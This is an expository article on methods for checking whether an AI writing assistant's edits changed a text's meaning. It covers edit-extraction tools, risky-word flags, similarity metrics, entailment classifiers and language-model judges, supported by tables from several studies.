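GPT-4 removed 79 percent of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37 percent of its removals matched theirs. Telling it to edit only what was necessary helped somewhat. With the simpler of two approaches, precision rose from 37 to 47 percent, but recall fell from 77 to 67 percent. This was an early 2024 version of GPT-4, so newer models may make fewer unnecessary edits.

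When 147 people compared the versions without knowing their origin, about 70 percent of the time they judged GPT-4's more neutral despite its extra changes, and they also tended to find it more fluent. Readers' preferences are therefore a poor guide to whether an edit stayed within its limits.

A small edit can still make a large change in meaning. One passage said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The Wikipedia editor changed this to "treats", which is a stronger and unproven medical claim. GPT-4 also changed the meaning, writing "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in another.

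### Extracting the changes

The most reliable way to get a complete list of changes is to have the model write only the replacements, which some assistants can do. The model must also identify where each one goes, and *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) notes that a search phrase can be ambiguous if it occurs more than once. One system that Kai and colleagues tested has a tool that rejects an edit unless its search phrase occurs exactly once in the source, and reports the error so that the model can try again.

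If the assistant returns a whole new text, software can reconstruct the list by aligning the two versions word by word. It looks for the cheapest way to turn one into the other by deleting, inserting and substituting words. Take this pair:

- Source: "The new valve may reduce leaks in most older pumps."
- Edited text: "The new valve reduces leaks in older pumps."

If every operation counts equally, the shortest alignment has three operations. One such alignment deletes "may", replaces "reduce" with "reduces" and deletes "most". Another replaces "may" with "reduces" and deletes "reduce" and "most". A person can see that the first is more sensible. ERRANT, a widely used toolkit for this task, can choose the first because its aligner also considers each word's part of speech and dictionary form, as *METC* (2026) describes. ERRANT then labels each edit as a missing word, an unnecessary word or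 a replacement.

The survey *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) points out that the list of changes depends on where the software divides one edit from the next. *Advancements in Arabic Grammatical Error Detection and Correction* (2023) gives an example in which a tool grouped changes across eight words into a single edit. A reader could easily miss a lost "not" in such a long entry, so shorter entries are safer for checking meaning.

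Authors should list the changes by comparing the original and edited texts, not by asking the assistant what it changed, because an assistant that altered a word by mistake may not report it.

### Flagging the risky words

Once the software has a list, it can move the riskiest edits to the top. A simple method is to flag every edit that adds, removes or replaces a word from one of these groups:

- Negations: "not", "no", "never", "without", and prefixes such as "un-"
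- Modals and hedges: "may", "must", "should", "will", "perhaps"
- Quantifiers: "all", "most", "some", "none", "only"
- Numbers, including dates and units
- Conditions: "if", "unless", "until", "except"
- Comparisons: "more", "less", "than", "outweigh"

This invented paragraph has one grammatical error: "The new valve may reduce leaks in most older pumps. It work well unless the pressure exceeds 40 bar. The engineers were not unhappy with it. Repairs rose in March, when the supplier replaced the contractor."

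Suppose an assistant returns: "The new valve reduces leaks in older pumps. It works well if the pressure exceeds 40 bar. The engineers were fairly happy with it. Repairs fell in March, when the contractor replaced the supplier."

| Source | Edited text | Flag | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| may reduce | reduces | Modal | A possible benefit becomes definite |
| most | (deleted) | Quantifier | The exceptions disappear |
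| work | works | None | Corrects the grammar |
| unless | if | Condition | Reverses the condition |
| not unhappy | fairly happy | Negation | Little or none for most readers |
| rose | fell | None | Reverses the trend |
| supplier | contractor | None | With the next edit, reverses who replaced whom |
| contractor | supplier | None | With the previous edit, reverses who replaced whom |

The word list flags four edits. Three change the meaning, and the fourth, "not unhappy" to "fairly happy", is a false alarm. The list misses the change from "rose" to "fell", because it contains neither word, and the reversed roles of the supplier and the contractor. If the swapped nouns count as one change, precision is 75 percent (three of four flags) and recall is 60 percent (three of five meaning changes). Recall matters more than precision in this task, whereas F0.5 gives more weight to precision. The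 author can dismiss a false alarm in a few seconds, but a missed reversal may end up in the published text.

Adding a dictionary of antonyms would flag a change from "rose" to "fell". Swapped roles are harder to detect. *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* (2023) notes that ERRANT's method of extracting edits does not account for words that move to a distant part of the sentence, so a swap appears as two unrelated replacements. Software could catch the swap of the supplier and the contractor by looking for a word that disappears in one place and reappears in another.

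That rule would still miss the self-driving-car reversal, because the assistant also replaced both nouns with synonyms. The basic word list would miss it too, because "do not outweigh" did not change. A broader rule would flag any edit in a clause that contains a negation or a comparison, even if the edit leaves the negation or comparison itself unchanged. It would catch this reversal but also flag many harmless edits, such as a corrected spelling in a clause containing "not".

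### When the list becomes too long

These methods work best when most of the words stay the same. Suppose a light edit makes 60 changes to a report of 300 sentences. At ten seconds each, the author can check them all in ten minutes. A heavy rewrite with five changes per sentence would produce 1,500 entries, which would take over four hours to check. Flags would still leave a long list, because a heavy rewrite also adds, removes and rephrases many of the words that trigger them.

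The entries also become less informative after a heavy rewrite. Alignment uses unchanged words as fixed points, and too few may remain to show which new phrase replaced which old one. The software may then pair words arbitrarily, or report a whole sentence as one replacement, so that the author has to compare the two sentences without help.

Moving material causes a similar problem. A paragraph that moves to another page usually appears in the list as a long deletion and a long insertion, even if its wording is unchanged. Laban and colleagues note that information can silently disappear or end up in the wrong place when a model restructures a whole document. If a sentence vanished during the move, the author could miss it because it would be one line of a long deletion they expected to see.

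An author who wants more than a grammar check can keep the list of changes manageable by working in stages. For example, they could accept or reject the grammar corrections first, then ask the assistant to polish only the paragraphs that need it, and check each of those separately. If most of the words in a paragraph have changed, the author can ask for a lighter edit or compare the two versions claim by claim instead of using the list.

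## Checking with similarity scores

When a heavy edit makes the list of changes too long to read, a similarity score can summarize how alike the two texts are in one number. However, the common scores mostly measure shared wording or topic, and a sentence usually shares both with its negation, so a high score doesn't show that the meaning survived. Researchers who study AI rewriting often report such scores as evidence that it did.

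### Word overlap

The simplest scores count the words that two texts share. Here, precision is the share of the edited text's words that also occur in the source, and recall is the share of the source's words that survive the edit. F1 combines them as F0.5 does, but weights them equally:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in source + words in edited text)

The table gives similarity scores for three edited versions of a twelve-word source sentence, "The drug is not safe for children under the age of five."

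| Edited text | Words | Shared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe for children under the age of five | 11 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| The medicine is not safe for children under the age of five | 12 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The medicine is unsafe for anyone younger than five | 9 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The copy without "not" scores highest, although its meaning is reversed. The faithful paraphrase in the last row scores less than half as much, so any threshold that rejected the reversed copy would also reject the paraphrase. Replacing "drug" with "medicine" lowers the score more than deleting "not" does, because a replacement adds an unmatched word as well as removing one.

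The same thing happens with the self-driving-car essay. The student's reason, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", has an F1 score of 0.71 against the assistant's reversed version. The correct reordering, "since the drawbacks outweigh the benefits", scores only 0.53, because it rightly drops "do not".

Translation researchers use more elaborate versions of this idea. BLEU counts matching runs of up to four words, and chrF counts matching runs of characters. Matching longer runs doesn't solve the problem. Nine of the ten two-word runs in the inverted drug sentence also occur in the source, but none of the eight in the paraphrase do.

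### Scores that use embeddings

BERTScore accepts approximate matches. A language model gives each token an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, and "drug" and "medicine" get similar embeddings. For each token in the edited text, software finds the most similar token in the source, and the average similarity of these matches is the precision. Recall is the same average calculated for each token in the source, and F1 combines the two.

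This raises the score of the paraphrase but barely lowers that of the inverted copy, because eleven of the source's twelve words still have a nearly identical match in the copy. If those eleven each scored 0.98 and "not" scored only 0.60 (invented figures), F1 would still be 0.96.

A sentence embedding represents a whole sentence or text as one list of numbers, often 768 or 1,024 of them. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists, a and b, point in the same direction:

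cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

Learned translation metrics are also trained on human judgments of quality. *The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) explains how COMET, a widely used metric of this kind, works. COMET separately encodes the original, the translation and a reference (a human translation of the same text). It then combines the three embeddings, partly by multiplying them and taking their differences number by number, and computes a quality score from the result. A related metric, UniTE, encodes the texts together, so the model can relate individual words across them before condensing the texts.

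CometKiwi, a member of the COMET family, doesn't need a reference translation. This makes it suitable for checking edits, where the only texts are the original and the edited version. But it was trained on translations, so its scores may not mean the same thing when both texts are in English.

### Why a sentence lies close to its negation

Language models learn embeddings from the contexts in which words appear. "Safe" and "dangerous" occur in similar sentences about drugs, toys and bridges, so they get similar embeddings. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) attribute the high similarity between sentences and their negations to this reliance on context. With MPNet, a popular embedding model, they found that "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that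 global warming is real."

This is fine for many uses. Many embedding models are meant for search, and someone who searches for "Is this drug safe for children?" wants to find the page that says it isn't. It becomes a problem when a checker uses the same score to decide whether two texts agree.

### Ranking errors and catching them

Embeddings do reflect negation, though. In *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026) started with English sentences and their correct Greek translations. Two translation experts made a second version of each translation with one deliberate error, giving 1,850 pairs of correct and faulty translations. The researchers then used five embedding models and CometKiwi to check whether the correct translation scored higher than the faulty one.

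The table shows how often it did. For the five embedding models, it gives the range of these frequencies and the range of average margins. The margin is how far the error lowered the cosine similarity.

| Planted error | Embeddings: correct one higher (%) | Embeddings: average margin | CometKiwi: correct one higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 90–95 | 0.015–0.067 | 99 |
| Antonym | 80–92 | 0.007–0.032 | 96 |
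| Modality | 79–96 | 0.006–0.027 | 98 |
| Reversed roles | 69–88 | 0.004–0.028 | 99 |
| Number | 97–99 | 0.013–0.052 | 89 |
| Name | 93–99 | 0.019–0.113 | 99 |
| Date or time | 93–100 | 0.013–0.039 | 72 |
| Tense or aspect | 47–71 | 0.001–0.006 | 83 |

CometKiwi does better on negation, modality and reversed roles, and worse on numbers and dates. The two methods miss different errors, which is a reason to combine them. An overall score can also be misleading. CometKiwi was right on 94 percent of all pairs, but its 72 percent on numbers and dates matters more for checking a timetable.

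These percentages come from a task that is easier than checking an edit. The test supplies a correct version of each sentence for comparison, but a person checking an edit has only one edited version and must decide whether its score is high enough. If correct versions score anywhere from 0.80 to 0.95, depending on the sentence, an inversion that lowers the score by 0.04 will usually leave it within that range, and no threshold will separate the good edits from the bad ones.

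*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) shows how small such a drop can be compared with the drop from harmless errors. Kim, Park and Kim used texts translated from English into German, Chinese and Korean. They left each machine translation unchanged and altered the human reference. They added or deleted a negation in some references, put typos in others, and replaced others with a neighbouring sentence from the same document. The table gives the average drop in each score. Each row has its own scale, so figures are comparable only within a row.

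| Score | Inverted negation | Typos in 30% of the reference | Neighbouring sentence instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 5.3 | 13.0 | 26.9 |
| BERTScore | 0.011 | 0.068 | 0.066 |
| UniTE | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| xCOMET | 0.073 | 0.214 | 0.463 |
| MetricX | 1.2 | 6.2 | 7.1 |

Each metric scored the inverted reference higher than the correct one in only 2 to 7 percent of cases. But typos that left the meaning clear to any reader lowered BERTScore about six times as much as a reversal did. Even xCOMET and MetricX, two of the strongest recent metrics, were more sensitive to the typos than to the reversals. The texts averaged about 47 words, so a missing "not" was a small part of what the metrics compared.

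By contrast, native speakers who compared a sample of the original and altered references preferred the original 99.8 percent of the time and called the rest ties. That figure covers every kind of alteration, including some glaring ones.

Kim and colleagues' main conclusion is that no metric detects swapped names. This is hard to accept as it stands. They report that chrF rose by 43 points after a swap, but a wrong name in the reference should normally share fewer characters with the translation than the right one. In the Greek test, the correct name scored higher at least 93 percent of the time. A fault in the data may explain the result, and the results for negation are safer to rely on.

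### Earlier challenge sets

Tests like these are called challenge sets. The best known is *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022), which covers 68 kinds of translation error. Each example pairs a good translation with a faulty one, and a metric succeeds if it scores the good one higher.

*ACES* (2023), a follow-up that tested the metrics entered at WMT, reports results as a correlation from −1 to 1. If ties count as failures, a correlation of τ means the good translation scored higher in (1 + τ)/2 of the examples. The table gives this fraction instead of the correlation.

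| Metric | Mistranslation (%) | Too specific (%) | Too general (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 39 | 8 | 7 |
| chrF | 58 | 15 | 20 |
| BERTScore | 66 | 41 | 36 |
| COMET-22 | 70 | 75 | 63 |
| CometKiwi | 81 | 88 | 80 |

Random guessing would score 50. BLEU and chrF scored far lower when the faulty translation was more specific or more general than the original, probably because it otherwise resembled the reference more closely than the good translation did. This is the same problem as in the drug example, found across many translations. Amrhein and colleagues therefore advised developers to give less weight to overlap with the reference and more to the original text. The same advice would suit light editing, where a change from "some patients" to "all patients" leaves nearly every word in place.

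The tool SMAUG produces such errors automatically by inserting text into correct translations or changing a negation, a name or a number. Rei and colleagues used it to make 2,610 faulty translations, then examined which words had most influenced each metric's score. When the planted error was a negation, name or number, the words that most influenced COMET's score were often not the erroneous ones. UniTE did better, and the researchers suspect this is because COMET encodes each text separately. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) had already found COMET less sensitive to wrong numbers and names than to other errors.

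Newer metrics have improved. *xCOMET* (2023) presents a metric that scores a sentence and marks the faulty words in it. Planted errors in negations, numbers and names usually lowered its score, typically by about 20 points out of 100. Kim and colleagues measured a smaller fall of 0.073, perhaps because they put the error in the reference, and a metric that also has the original text can partly discount a bad reference. *Remedy* (2025) reported the best overall ACES result up to that point.

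Progress on planted errors has not made these metrics dependable for judging good translations. *In the Blind* (2026) compared them with human ratings of translations by 37 systems. When people preferred one of two translations, MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET agreed with them only 56 to 58 percent of the time. Many of those pairs presumably differed only slightly, so the result is weak evidence about how well the metrics detect outright reversals of meaning. xCOMET also marked 6.77 errors per paragraph, while a human annotator marked 0.72, and it often rated errors major or critical when people had rated them minor. The false alarms matter more for editing than the low agreement does, because an author who received nine flags for every real problem would soon stop reading them.

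### Certainty changes that hardly move the score

These scores are even worse at detecting lost hedges. While developing their measure of certainty, Belem and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to make two minimally edited versions of each of 400 scientific findings, one more certain than the original and one less certain. The edits usually changed two to six words. For instance, "showed" might become "suggested", or "strong majorities" might become "It is a demonstrated fact that".

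The median cosine similarity between the originals and the edited versions was close to 1. Belem and colleagues reasonably treat this as a sign that the edits left the content alone apart from its certainty. But a checker who relied on cosine similarity would have approved nearly all of these changes. The researchers removed a few low-scoring pairs, but only because those pairs seemed incomplete or otherwise faulty. People could readily see the changes in certainty. Three of the researchers labelled 150 pairs by hand and agreed substantially on the deliberately altered ones (a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement).

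BERTScore did no better on hospital documents. Du and colleagues found that summaries and patient versions of these documents often lost their expressions of doubt, yet had BERTScores of 82 to 86.5 percent. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to keep uncertain statements uncertain in its summaries, the share of surviving diagnoses with the right level of certainty rose from 43 to 63 percent. The BERTScore rose only from 83.5 to 85.9 percent, which would hardly suggest an important change.

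A score of 82 percent is also less impressive than it seems. In Kim and colleagues' test, replacing the reference with a different sentence lowered BERTScore by only 0.066 on average, so scores use only a small part of the scale. The two studies may have used different underlying models, which would shift the scores, but a score of 82 percent would still need a baseline before it could count as evidence.

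### What "87 percent above 0.95" can certify

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied AI polishing in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite about 10,400 human texts, including essays, Reddit stories, political speeches and scientific abstracts. The prompts asked for improvements such as better grammar, clarity or conciseness. They then used an OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-ada-002, to measure the cosine similarity between each text and its rewrites, and 87 percent of the scores were above 0.95.

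Sourati and colleagues were mainly studying style. They found that having models rewrite people's writing made it more alike, and they needed to show that the models had not simply written about something else. The similarity scores support that well, because a rewrite that scores above 0.95 almost certainly has the same topic as its source and most of the same material.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, goes a little further, citing the 87 percent as evidence that the models "largely maintained the original meaning". That is fair if it refers to the gist of each text. But the figure doesn't show that 87 percent of the rewrites kept every claim, or that 87 percent of all claims were kept.

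One reason is that the researchers computed each score for a whole text, which dilutes any single error. If a text's embedding were the average of the embeddings of its 20 sentences, and any two of those sentences had a similarity of 0.5, an edit could reverse the meaning of one sentence and barely change the score. With a similarity of 0.8 between the old and new versions of that sentence, the whole text would still score above 0.999. With a similarity of zero, it would score about 0.995. Real embeddings aren't simple averages, but the arithmetic shows why a threshold of 0.95 for a whole text is easy to meet.

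The printed examples include a loss of this kind. In a story about someone strapped to a chair, several of the rewrites keep the leather straps, the wooden chair and the fact that the narrator can hardly move. The rewrite that aimed for conciseness drops all three. Few readers of a story would mind, but those details could matter in a police statement.

Two comparisons would make the 87 percent easier to interpret. Scoring unrelated texts from the same collection would show how low the scores go in practice. The second comparison would score copies of the sources with a few claims reversed. If 87 percent of those copies also scored above 0.95, the threshold could not be used to detect reversals. Sourati and colleagues state that no separate control group is appropriate, because each text serves as its own baseline. That makes sense for measuring changes of style, but it does not establish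 what a score of 0.95 means.

### Training embeddings to notice negation

Truong and colleagues tried to repair the embeddings. For each of about 31,000 sentences, they had GPT-3.5 write four negated versions and two hedged ones. One negated version had a negated verb, one had a word like "no" or "never", one had a prefix or suffix such as "un-", and one had an antonym. The hedged versions were sentences such as "I will probably go to school" for "I will go to school". They then trained MPNet further, so that each sentence's embedding moved closer to those of its hedged versions and away from those of its negated ones.

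After this training, the similarity of "Global warming is real" to the "hoax" sentence fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while its similarity to the "no doubt" sentence rose from 0.78 to 0.85. A threshold of 0.6 would now separate the two sentences.

Retraining improved MPNet's results on a harder test, NevIR, but the model still failed more than half the time. NevIR has pairs of search queries that differ in negation, with one right document for each, and a model must rank the documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. The original MPNet succeeded 8 percent of the time, presumably because it often put the same document first for both queries, and the retrained version succeeded 41 percent of the time. Retraining also lowered the model's score on ordinary search tasks from 43.1 to 35.8, though its average over 56 general datasets fell only from 58.8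 to 57.1.

The training could make the model worse at detecting lost hedges, because it treats "will probably go" as a good match for "will go". This teaches the model to ignore the difference that Belem and colleagues measure. The choice makes sense for separating agreement from denial, but a checker for light edits would need a third category for hedged versions, close to the source but distinguishable from it.

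Another remedy is to train the model on sentence pairs that it can't label correctly by counting shared words. In PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), the two sentences in each pair share most of their words but have the same meaning in only some of the pairs. "The supplier replaced the contractor" and "The contractor replaced the supplier" would be a typical pair with different meanings. To label such pairs correctly, a model has to learn from the order and roles of the words.

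High-overlap pairs resemble light edits much more closely than ordinary paraphrases do, so PAWS is useful for testing a checker as well as training one. Its scrambled pairs mainly test whether a checker catches swapped roles, and are of little use for testing changes to hedges. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) describes a dataset that uses sentences from PAWS-X, the multilingual version of PAWS, to create new examples of errors in tense and negation.

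### Where similarity scores still help

Only a low score is informative. In the Greek test, when the faulty translation contained a whole invented statement, four of the five embedding models gave the correct translation the higher score at least 99 percent of the time, and the fifth did so 85 percent of the time. If one paragraph of an edited report scores 0.70 while the rest score above 0.95, the assistant has probably dropped, added or replaced something there, and the author should read that paragraph first. Scoring each sentence or paragraph separately also avoids the dilution that affects whole-text scores.

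Embeddings can also help match sentences that a heavy rewrite has reordered. Software can compare every source sentence with every edited sentence and pair those with the highest similarity, even when a paragraph has moved to another page. A source sentence with no close partner may be missing from the edited text, and an edited sentence with no close partner may be an addition. The author, or another checking tool, can then compare the sentences within each pair. A sentence whose meaning has been reversed still scores as similar to its original, which helps here because the software will probably pair the two.

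Similarity scores are also useful for comparing how heavily different prompts or models rewrite. A company choosing an editing prompt could measure shifts in embedding space, as Abdulhai and colleagues did. It could score thousands of documents in minutes and discard the prompts that rewrite too much, but it would still need a different test for reversals of meaning.

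## Checking with entailment models and language model judges

Similarity scores rate a sentence and its negation as near matches. Entailment classifiers are better suited to detecting changes of meaning because they are trained on sentence pairs labelled by people, including many in which one sentence contradicts the other. A user can also give both texts to a language model and ask whether the meaning has changed. Both methods seem to work best on short passages, and the language model's accuracy depends heavily on what it is asked to check.

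### Running a classifier in both directions

An entailment classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives a probability to each of three labels. The premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither, which researchers call "neutral". *Revisiting NLI* (2025), a study of ways to grade chatbots' answers, uses a typical classifier, a DeBERTa model trained on 885,242 labelled pairs from 33 datasets. (NLI, or natural language inference, is the usual name for this task.)

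To check an edit, software pairs each source sentence with its edited version and runs the classifier twice, swapping premise and hypothesis the second time. The two labels together show whether and how the edit changed the claim.

| Source as premise | Edited sentence as premise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Entailment | Kept |
| Neutral | Entailment | Strengthened |
| Entailment | Neutral | Weakened |
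| Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradicted |
| Neutral | Neutral | Replaced |

For example, if an edit changes "The pills may cause drowsiness" to "The pills will cause drowsiness", the classifier should give "neutral" with the original sentence as premise and "entailment" with the edited sentence as premise. A checker that ran only the second test would approve the edit.

If two sentences can't both be true, each contradicts the other. So if the classifier returns "contradiction" in one direction and "entailment" in the other, at least one label is wrong and the author should check the pair.

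If an edit splits a long sentence in two, the software should join the halves before comparing them with the original, because each half alone will look like a weakened version of it. A sentence that begins with "It" may need the previous sentence for context. The software should also list every sentence pair that fails, because an average would hide a single error, as a whole-text similarity score does.

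### Accuracy on negation and modality

Classifiers trained on general entailment data can fail badly on negation. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained two older language models, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, on a standard collection of entailment pairs. Both scored only 6 percent on NMoNLI, a test of how negation affects entailment, and 63 to 64 percent on ScoNe-NLI, which also tests the scope of negation.

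NMoNLI is hard because negation reverses the usual direction of entailment. For example, deleting "serious" from "no serious side effects" strengthens the claim. The test has two possible answers, so a score of 6 percent is far worse than guessing and suggests that the classifiers ignored the negation. Such a classifier would probably label the deletion of "serious" a weakening. Training on examples from the tests raised accuracy above 99 percent on many of their parts, so the errors were mostly due to the original training data.

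Newer language models can answer entailment questions without special training. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, found that Qwen3-8B was nearly perfect on simple sentence pairs, such as "John did not visit PlaceA" and "John visited PlaceA". It was 80.2 percent accurate on 620 pairs of more natural sentences. These pairs came in groups of four, with a negation in neither sentence, only the first, only the second, or both. Qwen3-8B got all four pairs right in only 54.8 percent of the groups, and the smaller Phi-4 Mini did so in 18.1 percent.

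*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with more than 90 percent overall accuracy generally handled negation well, although GPT-4o performed at chance or below on some kinds of argument.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on modality by asking what follows from sentences such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party". Two of the inferences tested, from "might" to "probably" and from "probably" to "certainly", match common editing errors. Models should reject both. Across all models and question wordings, accuracy was 44.7 percent on the first and 68.3 percent on the second, where guessing would score 50 percent.

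Many of the models leaned towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Only nine scored above 50 percent both when the right answer was "yes" and when it was "no". The best models did much better on plainly worded questions. Gemma 4 31B accepted 97.7 percent of the valid inferences and rejected 98.0 percent of the invalid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 99.4 percent of the valid inferences but rejected only 64.8 percent of the invalid ones, so it would miss many strengthened claims.

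Negative questions caused the most trouble. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 78 percent of the time when the question began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", but only 21 percent of the time when it began "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". The wording is partly at fault, because English speakers often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite a "yes". Hasan and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so a judge that uses it may do better. Even so, prompt writers can easily avoid such questions.

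### Asking both texts the same questions

Another kind of checker generates questions, answers them separately from each text and compares the answers. QAGS and QuestEval use this approach to check summaries. It could also be applied to an edit that drops "may" and "most", changing "The new valve may reduce leaks in most older pumps" to "The new valve reduces leaks in older pumps".

| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the edited text |
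|---|---|---|
| What could reduce leaks? | The new valve | The new valve |
| In which pumps? | Most older pumps | Older pumps |
| Is the reduction certain? | No | Yes |

A checker that used only the first question would approve the edit. Questions about names and things can miss lost hedges, so the software also needs questions about certainty, quantity and conditions. It should generate questions from both the original and the edited text, because questions based only on the edited text may not cover what the edit deleted.

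This approach could catch errors that a list of risky words misses. For example, the question "Does the writer think the benefits or the drawbacks are greater?" has opposite answers in the two versions of the self-driving-car essay, and "Whom did the supplier replace?" would expose swapped roles. The weak point is the choice of questions, since the checker can't detect a change that none of them cover.

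### Longer documents

In a long document, the checker must first find the passage that supports each sentence. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six automatic checks of whether a summary agrees with its source. For each summary sentence, their software retrieved the most similar source passages, scored the sentence against each one and kept the highest score. It then averaged these scores across the summary. The table shows the average scores from three of the checks for human-written summaries.

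| Check | Court judgments | Science fiction | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The summaries may have contained some mistakes, but surely too few to justify scores this low. SummaC-Conv, which uses an entailment classifier, also gave lower scores to harmless paraphrases of the court summaries, at 0.21 on average. A user who set a strict threshold would reject a lot of sound text.

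Including more of the source around each retrieved sentence often improved the checks. With two extra sentences on either side, AlignScore's average for the court summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64. Missing context is mostly not a problem for light edits, because each sentence has a clear counterpart in the source, but it becomes one when a heavy rewrite merges sentences or spreads one claim over a whole paragraph.

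Mujahid and colleagues also had GPT-4o add negations that were supposed to leave the meaning unchanged, such as replacing "expensive" with "not inexpensive". MiniCheck's average score for the court summaries fell from 0.84 to 0.40, which they treat as a weakness in handling negation. But some of the lower scores may be correct, because GPT-4o didn't always preserve the meaning. One original summary said that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and GPT-4o's version said that they do not.

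A separate entailment classifier labelled 54 to 68 percent of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, compared with at most about 5 percent for any other type of rewriting. Mujahid and colleagues respond that a sentence can seem contradictory on its own while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. Nobody checked the sentences by hand, so it is unclear how many of the low scores were mistakes.

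### Detectors trained on translation errors

The most similar task with ready-made training data is critical error detection in translation, where a detector reads a source sentence and its translation and decides whether the translation seriously changes the meaning. *How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models small enough to run on a laptop could do this for English–German translation. A model that small would let someone check a confidential document without sending it to an outside company.

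They measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of errors the detector caught, and FN is the number it missed. TN is the number of good translations it passed, and FP is the number it wrongly flagged. A perfect detector scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. Plain accuracy can mislead when errors are rare. In the WMT21 training data, about 28 percent of the pairs contained an error, so a detector that passed everything would be right about 72 percent of the time.

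Chopra and colleagues first gave the models only instructions, then added 12 labelled examples to the prompt, and finally fine-tuned them on the datasets' training pairs. The table gives the MCC for two of the five models.

| Model and method | WMT21 | WMT22 | SynCED-EnDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, instructions only | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B, with 12 examples | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
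| Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, instructions only | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, with 12 examples | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuned | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Fine-tuning helped most, but the results depend even more on the data. The WMT21 errors came from real machine translations, whereas those in *SynCED-EnDe 2025* were added deliberately. Its sentences come from Stack Exchange forums and British government guidance. DeepL translated them, and GPT-4o then inserted one error into half of the translations. Humans checked the 1,000 test pairs, but only language models checked the 8,000 training pairs.

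Planted errors may be easier to detect for reasons that have little to do with meaning. If GPT-4o rewrote only the faulty sentences, a detector could learn to recognise GPT-4o's style. Errors also make up half of the planted set, and its labels are probably more consistent than those for the real translations. XLM-R, an older language model, has the same gap, scoring an MCC of 0.46 on WMT21 and over 0.8 on the planted errors.

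An MCC of 0.88 on a balanced set means the detector is right about 94 percent of the time. If it were equally accurate on a light edit that changed 60 sentences and reversed the meaning of one, it would probably catch the reversal and raise three or four false alarms, which an author could check in a minute. The WMT21 results suggest it would do much worse on real errors.

These detectors would also need new training data to be useful for editing. The planted errors fall into the same five categories as in the WMT21 task, none of which is specifically for hedges, so training on them does little to teach a detector to flag a change from "may" to "will". Even on the planted errors, Gemma 3 1B had trouble with subtle reversals of sentiment.

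### An audit of four judges

Kaliutau tested language model judges on the kinds of change that the translation data neglects, planting one change in each of 80 passages written by language models. Forty changes affected modality, 29 affected frequency or quantity, and 11 affected precision. In one passage, the description of a mineral sample changed from "roughly 1.5 percent water" by weight to "exactly 1.5 percent".

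Each judge assessed the passages under three conditions:

- **Bare edit:** the planted change was the only difference from the source.
- **Rewrite:** Gemma 4 31B had also reworded every other sentence, while copying the altered sentence exactly.
- **Checklist:** the judge saw the same rewrite, but with a list of things to check.

In every call, the judge received the source and three other versions in random order. One had the planted change, one differed from the source only in its heading, and one explicitly contradicted the source. The judge decided whether each version preserved the meaning and gave a short reason. The planted change always altered a claim, so any approval of that version was a false approval.

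| Judge | False approvals, bare edit | False approvals, rewrite | False approvals, checklist | Rise with rewriting (points) | Fall with checklist (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 | 35.1 | 54.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
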